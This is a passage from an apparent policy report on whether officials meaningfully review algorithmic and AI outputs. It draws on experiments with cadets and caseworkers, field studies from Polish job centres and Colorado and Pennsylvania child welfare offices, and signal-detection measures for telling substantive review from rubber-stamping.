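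The 55 per cent figure depends on the task and the pay, so it does not apply directly to public decisions. Marta and another claimant should both receive a benefit if they meet the conditions, so a benefits official does not choose between them. The experiment's choice is closer to deciding which claims to investigate or which jobseekers to help first. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, calls for organisations to stop relying on individual reviewers and build wider systems of oversight. The experiment supports the criticism of individual review better than it supports the alternative, which the researchers did not test.

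### When the right answer is known

Two recent experiments come closer to measuring whether people correct errors, because the researchers knew the right answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Recording the first answer let the researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

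The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

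They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust of the AI, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, and seems to include people who already agreed with the advice. The public made about 1,580 easier decisions with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45 per cent with AI), and the analysis contains 1,592. It should contain far fewer if the researchers had kept only decisions where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

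Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and in practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent of answers correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public. As in the Dutch experiments, neither group changed its answers significantly more often in response to advice from an AI than from a human.

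The cadets did respond to descriptions of the adviser's testing. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told it had undergone "extensive testing", and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still going on. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it is sensible to prefer a tested system. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A supplier's description of its product could reassure an agency's staff in the same way.

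The second experiment is closer to welfare work and concerns chatbot advice written by a language model. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. Experts had verified the answers. The researchers showed chatbot suggestions to 94 of the caseworkers and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

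On average, the chatbots' suggestions helped a great deal. Caseworkers without them got 49 per cent of the questions right. The least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised that by 8 percentage points, and the most accurate raised it by 27.

The average combines correct and wrong chatbot suggestions, which had opposite effects. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had wrong suggestions to show, caseworkers without a chatbot scored 38 per cent. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, but only four of the 35 questions were easy.

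On these figures, a chatbot that was right on only 34 per cent of such questions would leave average accuracy unchanged, because a correct suggestion helps about twice as much as a wrong one harms. A more accurate chatbot would raise the average, but a client whose question it got wrong would be worse off than if the caseworker had not seen the suggestion. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would miss these clients, whom human review is supposed to protect.

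The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, whatever its quality, so they also failed to use some good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 per cent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. More trust would help with a perfect chatbot, but with an imperfect one it would also lead caseworkers to accept more mistakes, so they needed a way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

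The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so they could not check a suggestion by looking up the rule, as they might at work. On the other hand, the researchers had selected clear, well-written suggestions, and caseworkers did not have to spend time writing prompts. About 37 per cent of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

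### What short experiments leave out

None of these participants had a queue of claims to clear. The cadets had only seconds for each aircraft, but that is different from having to finish 90 files by the end of the day. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with chatbot suggestions and 38 without, so they were not using the chatbot to work faster. The desire to save effort is one of the main suspected causes of automation bias, and these experiments gave people little reason to save effort.

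The experiments also gave people little time to get used to a system. Participants in the teacher experiments made only one decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that usually work, and they call for experiments with repeated use. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has approved 200 correct refusals in a row may not check Marta's very carefully.

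Participants also did not have to justify an override to a supervisor. Supervision could make officials more likely to accept the output if managers count completed cases, or more likely to check it if managers ask why they accepted it. Nor can a survey reproduce the conversations in which colleagues decide together what a score means. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of such conversations among child welfare workers making decisions about real families.

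## How do officials use algorithmic recommendations in real offices?

Between 2014 and 2019, job counsellors in Poland almost always accepted a computer's classification of an unemployed person, though many job centres thought the system did not help them. Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, hardly ever changed a decision because of a risk score. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, took risk scores into account, but departed from them more often when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. All three places formally had human review, but they differed in how much time officials had, what else officials knew about the case, and whether they saw the computer's answer before forming their own.

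### Polish job centres

From 2014, every public job centre in Poland had to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person using a 24-item electronic questionnaire. The software filled in eight of the answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the rest.

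The Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, which were added together, and a higher total meant lower "employability". People who said the job centre should find them work got 7 points. People who had registered mainly for health insurance got 4, and women got 1 point because of their sex. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third.

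The second profile gave access to the widest range of training, apprenticeships and subsidies. People in the third were excluded from the regular programmes and could use only optional or outsourced ones that few job centres offered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this exclusion may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile did, however, offer free health insurance without any duty to look for work. Flaszyńska reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020) that the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some people chose their answers to be placed in that profile.

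Counsellors could change the profile the software proposed, but they seldom did. According to labour ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska), they changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. About half the counsellors had never changed one. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?", Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) adds that nobody had changed a profile in almost a third of job centres. These figures cover only the first half-year, and the researchers think changes probably became more common later.

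Their own 2019 survey suggests that the reluctance persisted. They asked one randomly chosen member of staff at each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. Fifty-eight per cent said they always or usually corrected it, but 33 per cent said they usually or always left it alone.

Automation bias is a poor explanation for this, because many job centres were dissatisfied with the system. Flaszyńska reports that in a 2016 ministry survey of 327 centres, 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. Officials can distrust a recommendation and still approve it if disagreeing is more trouble.

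Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry, by contrast, treated counsellors' acceptance of the tool's results as evidence that it measured what it was supposed to measure. Yet the ministry also acknowledged in its documents that counsellors avoided making corrections, and it later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage them to make more. It never properly tested the tool's validity, and "employability" cannot be observed directly. If the tool had predicted who would still be unemployed after a year, the ministry could have checked those predictions against what happened. Without such a check, nobody could say whether a correction rate of 0.58 per cent was far too low or about right.

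### Why counsellors seldom said no

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of factor that shape oversight by frontline staff. The earlier Polish studies contain examples of each.

Counsellors were allowed to change a profile, but the ministry had introduced the tool as an objective replacement for their subjective judgement. Under its handbook, they could change a result when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This advice is meant to catch people who manipulate their answers, and it does little for someone whose situation the questionnaire has misdescribed.

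The way offices were organised affected profiling because counsellors had little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where a person might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

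Professionalism concerns how officials understand their role, including whether they see the decision as theirs. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the same two researchers, discusses this and connects differences between individual counsellors to responsibility for decisions and to ways of working around the system.

The software made it easier to accept a profile than to change it. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. Accepting a profile required no justification, even if the profile was wrong.

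Much of the counsellors' influence came earlier, when they entered the answers. The questionnaire asked what made it difficult for the person to take a job, but the list of possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, and it had no "other" option. One counsellor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless person if employers wanted a residential address, and "lack of job search skills" if the problem was hygiene. Counsellors also sometimes made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. In the 2019 survey, 61 per cent of staff said that they heard answers that were not on the list in at least half of their interviews.

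The override figures include none of this, so 0.58 per cent understates how far people shaped the results. But it hardly counts as review, because the ministry advised counsellors not to show people the possible answers, so a person could not see or correct the one the counsellor had ticked. There was also no procedure for appealing against a profile. Poland's human rights commissioner complained about this in a case before the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, the country's constitutional court. The court found parts of the scheme unconstitutional in 2018, and the government abolished profiling in June 2019.

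### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Polish studies cannot show whether officials recognise a wrong output, because nobody knew which outputs were wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's software made wrong outputs easier to identify, though not with certainty.

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. The tool uses public records, such as those on welfare, health and criminal justice, to score each report from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, and another whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child involved. If a child's removal score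 is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

The county later disclosed that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores based on incomplete histories. Most of these scores were nearly correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with what workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The fault offered a rare opportunity because an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers show workers false scores for real children.

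The researchers first checked whether workers used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because its resources limited the number, but the mix of reports it investigated changed. Among reports whose correct score would have made investigation "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers were good at noticing risk that the score had missed. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They referred reports that should have been labelled "mandatory" at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

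Workers were less good at rejecting false alarms. Of the reports labelled "mandatory" by mistake, they sent 57 per cent for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with that label. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 is not a low risk, and the caller may have described something alarming. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference between exaggerated scores and correct ones.

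The Allegheny workers caught false alarms less reliably than missed risks. Their caution is understandable in child protection, where officials usually fear overlooking a child in danger more than any other mistake. But the same pattern matters for benefits, because a fraud model harms honest claimants mainly through false alarms.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the same model would have produced with correct data. The corrected score could still be a bad prediction about the child. Some recalculated scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when officials identified a different person as the alleged abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had less effect than the fault.

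When workers investigated a report with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers later offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. So the workers seem to have picked out families that other officials also thought needed help. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score alone, but an offer of services is a professional judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

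The researchers found no sign that the tool had worsened racial disparities through selective adherence. Investigations of reports that qualified for the "mandatory" label increased for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. The rate at which workers investigated these reports did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers were able to correct some of the scores. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they could still see a previous case that the tool had counted as zero. They also had time to look and had experience making these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they wonder whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

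Another possible reason is that the tool gave no explanation. A list of the data behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. As it was, they corrected individual cases, apparently without realising that the software had a fault.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County's tool also produced a score from 1 to 20, which predicted how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years. Its developers had trained it on records from the rest of the Denver area, and it used 460 pieces of information about past contact with child welfare and public benefits. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, and even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35 per cent chance.

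Teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports to investigate. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and reached an initial decision together. Teams with access to the tool opened the score only after that, and were supposed to consider it before making the decision final. The county recorded 52 meetings for Eiermann and colleagues, but 11 recordings were not saved properly. The researchers read transcripts of the other 41, which covered 207 reports, to see how teams talked about the scores.

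When the score supported their decision, caseworkers said so and did not discuss it further. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone criticised a score that agreed with the team. Similarly, the Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement. A wrong score and a wrong first impression could therefore have reinforced each other without anyone objecting.

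Teams gave little weight to scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores "useless". For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children with that score whom the authorities would be expected to remove, but caseworkers discussed only the score. No team agreed on a percentage above which it would normally investigate, perhaps because the percentages barely changed across the middle of the scale.

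Teams often expected a particular score, and sometimes made a game of guessing it before they looked. Scores that contradicted the team's view led to more discussion, mostly about what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers argued that the tool lacked context and gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks such as alcohol. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the county had already investigated them.

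Some of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not take account of a child's recent injury or a parent's relapse after a divorce. Other objections were mistaken. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use these records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

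Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In the first, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked important details. After the score came back as 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again. They could have come from scratching, but the report had not ruled out abuse, and the team changed its decision. In the second, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two.

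In both cases, the score prompted the team to look again at evidence it already had, which is arguably how decision support should work. We don't know whether either change was right. Two in 207 somewhat understates the score's influence, because only some of the teams had access to it.

The researchers also tested whether teams investigated reports with higher scores more often, and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). They take this to confirm that the scores seldom changed decisions. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with odds of investigation about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A correlation would also be hard to interpret, because the score and the caseworkers both drew on the family's history and might agree without either influencing the other.

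A randomised trial in the same county avoids that problem because chance determined whether a team could see the score. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also worked on the transcript study, ran the trial. Eiermann and colleagues report that its effects were unexpectedly modest. Access to the score did not make teams less likely to dismiss low-risk reports, but it made them slightly more likely to investigate high-risk ones. The two changed decisions fit that pattern, since both led to more scrutiny. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

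The transcripts come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The county has since updated the tool. Teams may also treat a familiar score differently from one they still consider experimental.

### Why the offices differ

The table sets out the main differences between the three offices.

| | Polish job centres | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
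|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One counsellor | A call worker, sometimes with a supervisor | A team |
| When the output appears | After the interview, as the proposed result | Alongside the call and the records | After the team's initial decision |
| What it takes to disagree | A written reason, which the system logs | A supervisor's approval to dismiss a "mandatory" case | Nothing in the software, though a supervisor may review the decision |
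| Average time | 5 minutes for an interview | No figure | 12 minutes for a report |
| What officials did | Changed 0.58% of profiles | Dismissed 34% of "mandatory" cases | Changed two decisions after a high score |

The figures in the last row measure different things. In Poland the computer's answer stood unless a counsellor changed it, while in Douglas County the team's answer stood unless someone reopened it after seeing the score. Changing the existing answer took effort in both places, and people seldom did it. The order of the steps may therefore partly explain why the Polish counsellors appeared to defer to the computer more than the Douglas County teams did. An agency that wants officials to form their own view could ask for it before showing them the output, but they may then ignore good advice, as the Douglas County teams perhaps did.

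Time probably matters too. In twelve minutes, a team in Douglas County could read the history and argue about the cuts on a child's skin, while a Polish counsellor with five minutes could barely ask the questions. But the effect of time is hard to isolate because the counsellor also had to collect the data during the interview, whereas the Douglas County team spent its time interpreting existing data.

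Independent information may matter even more. The Allegheny fault affected the calculation but not the underlying records, so workers who opened the records could see what the tool had missed. Polish counsellors had no second source for most of the questionnaire. They had entered the answers themselves, so checking the result largely meant checking their own interpretation of a short conversation.

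Marta's case is closer to the Polish situation than to the Allegheny one because the record itself is wrong. The Allegheny result gives some reason to hope that officials will catch errors made in producing a score from a correct record. It gives little reason to expect them to catch errors in the record itself, unless they also have another source of information like the hotline call. In Marta's case, that would be her application form or a conversation with her.

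Discussion had mixed effects. In both cases that changed, one caseworker's unease made the others reconsider. A counsellor working alone has no colleague to raise such doubts. But team members also helped one another explain away scores they disliked. None of the studies compared teams with individuals, so the benefit of discussion is plausible but unproven.

Officials in all three offices had some discretion, unlike assessors in Australian aged care, who could not overrule the system. The Polish case shows that a formal power may be of little use when exercising it takes time and attracts attention from superiors. Needing a supervisor's approval was also an obstacle in Allegheny County, but workers still dismissed a third of the "mandatory" cases. Perhaps asking a supervisor in the same office was easier than leaving a written record for a ministry, but the two offices differed in too many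 other ways to be sure.

### Drafts written by language models

Some agencies are starting to use language models to draft decisions, which an official then approves. Nevada's unemployment appeals are one example. None of the three offices worked this way, and what is known about scores applies only partly to drafted decisions.

Like the Polish profile, a draft puts the software's answer first, and that answer stands unless somebody changes it. But a draft also gives reasons. An official who reads "the claimant resigned on 3 May" can look for the resignation in the file, which is easier than finding out why a family scored 15. The same sentence could mislead an official who has not read the file, because it looks like a finding that somebody has already made. A draft can also leave out evidence, and an official has to know what is in the file to notice.

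Language models can use the narrative details that the Douglas County caseworkers complained their tool ignored. Eiermann and colleagues list such tools among the open research questions. With such a tool, caseworkers would lose one of their best reasons for disagreeing with the output, and it is unclear whether they would find other reasons or agree more often.

Wrong chatbot suggestions roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy on the questions concerned in the Los Angeles experiment, so wrong drafts could also mislead officials deciding appeals. But those caseworkers were answering multiple-choice questions and did not have to sign a ruling. An official deciding an appeal might take more care because of the hearing record and a legal duty to the claimant, or less because of a backlog. To find out, an agency could have some officials write their own decision before seeing the draft, then compare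 both versions with the evidence from the hearing. Counting how many drafts officials approve would repeat the Polish ministry's mistake.

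## How can substantive review be told from rubber-stamping?

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. A TechDispatch briefing reports that outside auditors found officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. It accepts that the officers may have trusted the tool, but questions whether they were using their own judgement. The rate of agreement isn't enough to tell, because officers who override one recommendation in twenty may be catching the worst mistakes or picking cases more or less at random.

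### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an agency's software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers, Ines and Viktor, each go through all 1,000 decisions and override 50.

| | Ines | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed (of 100) | 45 (45%) | 5 (5%) |
| Right outputs changed (of 900) | 5 (0.6%) | 45 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 140 |
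| d′ | about 2.4 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think Ines and Viktor equally careful. But Ines removes 45 errors and adds 5, while Viktor removes 5 and adds 45, so there would be fewer wrong decisions if he approved everything. He finds errors no better than chance, since a tenth of the files are wrong and 50 picked at random would include 5 wrong ones on average. He may read every file closely, and so not be rubber-stamping, but his review isn't substantive if he reacts to details that have nothing to do with whether the output is right.

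The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, a general readiness to override or to approve. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

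d′ = z(share of wrong outputs changed) − z(share of right outputs changed)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For Ines, z(45%) is −0.13 and z(0.56%) is −2.54, a difference of about 2.4. Viktor changes 5 per cent of both kinds, so his difference is 0.

Each file can be pictured as leaving the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. The d′ is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right outputs arouse, and response bias is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before acting. If Ines acted on weaker suspicions with the same d′, she might catch 80 of the wrong outputs but change about 52 right ones, raising total errors from 60 to 72. Because d′ is the same in both cases, it can't settle which is better. An agency might prefer the second, despite the extra errors, if most of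 the errors she caught were wrongful refusals that cost people their rent and most of those she added were small overpayments.

d′ can also make a reviewer who changes almost nothing look effective. Someone who changed one wrong output and one right one would have a d′ of about 0.7, despite missing 99 errors. An agency therefore also needs to know the share of errors the reviewer catches.

Reviewers can override an algorithm often without improving on its decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk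 ones. For each judge, the researchers worked out how much misconduct there would have been had the algorithm chosen whom to release, at the same overall release rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them made overrides no better than random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's choices.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, but paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as substance abuse. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious felony while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on what the better judges do differently as only suggestive, because the study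 covered 62 judges. Misconduct is also only one measure of a bail decision, and a judge may have had other reasons for an override.

### Finding the errors that reviewers miss

The table was easy to fill in because the example came with the right answers, which a real agency would have to find. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions as a follow-up to TechDispatch, lists the error detection rate and override frequency as things to track. To calculate the error detection rate, someone has to know about the errors that reviewers approved.

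An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors. TechDispatch describes airport software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could add invented claims to the queue, some with correct outputs and some with wrong ones, and calculate each reviewer's d′ directly. But it can only plant mistakes that someone has thought of. If nobody at the agency knows that an employer can report a one-off payment as monthly income, nobody will plant a case like Marta's. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented files, and frequent planted errors could make them more alert than usual.

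Another method is to have a second official decide the same claim without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. This helps show whether officials are deferring to the software or would have agreed with it anyway. VioGén's 95 per cent figure can't show this, because some officers would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first judgement already matches the advice. If blind assessors refuse 20 per cent of a set of claims and officials who see the output refuse 35 per cent of the same set, the output is probably influencing the officials. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, though, and two officials who rely on the same false wage record will make the same wrong decision.

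Audits of random samples give the most accurate picture, provided the auditors check facts outside the file. An auditor who calls Marta's employer will discover the 600, while one who only compares 1,900 with the limit will confirm the refusal. The sample also has to be large. EDPS gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. For Ines, that would be 100 files with about 10 wrong outputs, of which she would have caught 4 or 5. With so few errors in the sample, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. The agency could pool several months of files, or audit every override and a large sample of approvals. Auditing only the overrides would show that Viktor's are mostly mistakes, but it would miss the 55 errors that Ines approved.

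TechDispatch also objects to sampling because auditors find errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and because people outside the sample get no correction unless the agency looks for similar cases. Both objections apply more to using sampling to replace review than to using it to measure review.

Time per case is easy to collect, since most systems already log it, but it is useful mainly for ruling out substantive review. An official who approves a refusal eight seconds after opening a file with three pay slips has not read them. A long time proves little, because officials may leave a file open during lunch, or on purpose if they know that managers monitor the time. The Los Angeles caseworkers took almost the same time per question with and without chatbot suggestions, yet their accuracy differed greatly.

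Finally, an agency can check which approved decisions a tribunal later overturns. These cases provide an independent judgement and often new evidence. But they include only people who appealed, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour. The measure would also overrate an official whose claimants tend to give up.

If an agency could use only one of these methods, random audits with outside evidence would be the best choice, because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. Planted errors are a good addition when real errors are too rare for a sample to contain many.

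### What substantive review requires

Reviewers must be able to change an output to correct it, so this condition for substantive review needs no experimental evidence. The other conditions that researchers and regulators propose are claims about how people behave, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

Access to independent evidence has fairly strong support as a sign of substantive review. The better bail judges used facts that the algorithm lacked, and the Allegheny call workers, who could open the original records, caught many scores that were too low. Neither study isolated the effect of this access, because the officials with better information may also have been better in other ways. There is still reason to expect it to matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and a reviewer can't respond to a cue that isn't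 there. For example, even Ines will approve the refusal if the review screen shows only the register's figure for Marta.

There is little evidence on how the time available affects the quality of review. TechDispatch relies on a 2017 aviation paper for its claim that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and the Polish interviews were too short for much checking. No study here gave benefits officials different amounts of time per file and compared how many errors they caught. EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift but doesn't suggest a number. An agency could work one out by measuring how long it takes to read an application, find a pay slip and call an employer.

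Review can also weaken over months as officials get used to a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later made mistakes, they were worse at noticing even obvious ones. The EDPS suggests rotating staff between tasks and periodically testing how they decide without the system.

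Training has mixed results. TechDispatch cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training later showed less automation bias, and it recommends teaching officials with real examples of wrong outputs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, calls the benefits of training inconsistent. Professional knowledge helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors and paid online participants saw wrong AI answers without any explanation. The tutors ended up wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent. TechDispatch also describes a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

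Officials also need to be able to disagree without a penalty. TechDispatch argues that they may approve an output because they fear the consequences of overriding one that turns out to be right. In Poland, it adds, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from another bail study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Judges can share the blame with the algorithm if they release someone on its advice and it goes badly, but not if they override it.

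This supports the claim that penalties affect how often officials disagree, but it doesn't show that officials who no longer fear a penalty disagree in the right cases. Viktor might override 100 outputs instead of 50. Incentives can also have effects the agency did not plan. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave job-centre caseworkers predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, hoping the caseworkers would put more effort into those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

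The last condition, which is supported only by argument, is that officials record their reasons for agreeing with an output as well as for overriding it. In Poland, approving an output was easier than changing it. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that difference and give auditors a record to read. EDPS wants institutions to record and analyse all overrides and to be able to trace every decision to its grounds, but it does not ask officials to explain why they approved an output.

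An official with a long queue who must give a reason for each refusal will soon paste "income above limit" into every one. A narrower question, such as "Which document did you check the income against?", might work better, because an official who had checked none would at least have to notice that. Nobody appears to have tested whether this catches more errors.

### Making officials judge first

Several teams have tried to improve review by changing what reviewers see and when they see it. The most useful test of each design is whether it raises d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or only makes them more sceptical of all advice. Greater scepticism reduces how often reviewers follow correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

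Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. Such designs may, for example, make people wait, or have them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Among 199 participants, forcing reduced over-reliance (following the AI when it was wrong) compared with simply showing an explanation. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people also followed the AI less when it was right, so much of the effect may have been a change in response bias, meaning a general shift away from following the AI.

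The designs have practical drawbacks too. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants often found the most effective designs frustrating. An official who has to use one 60 times a day might well look for a way round it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also reports that three of the designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

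Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a more radical design in which a person and an AI system decide each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 existing judgements about topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The procedure was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

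People handle advice badly. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, of only about 0.4. In disagreements where the AI was right, a tiebreaker who had not seen its answer sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time.

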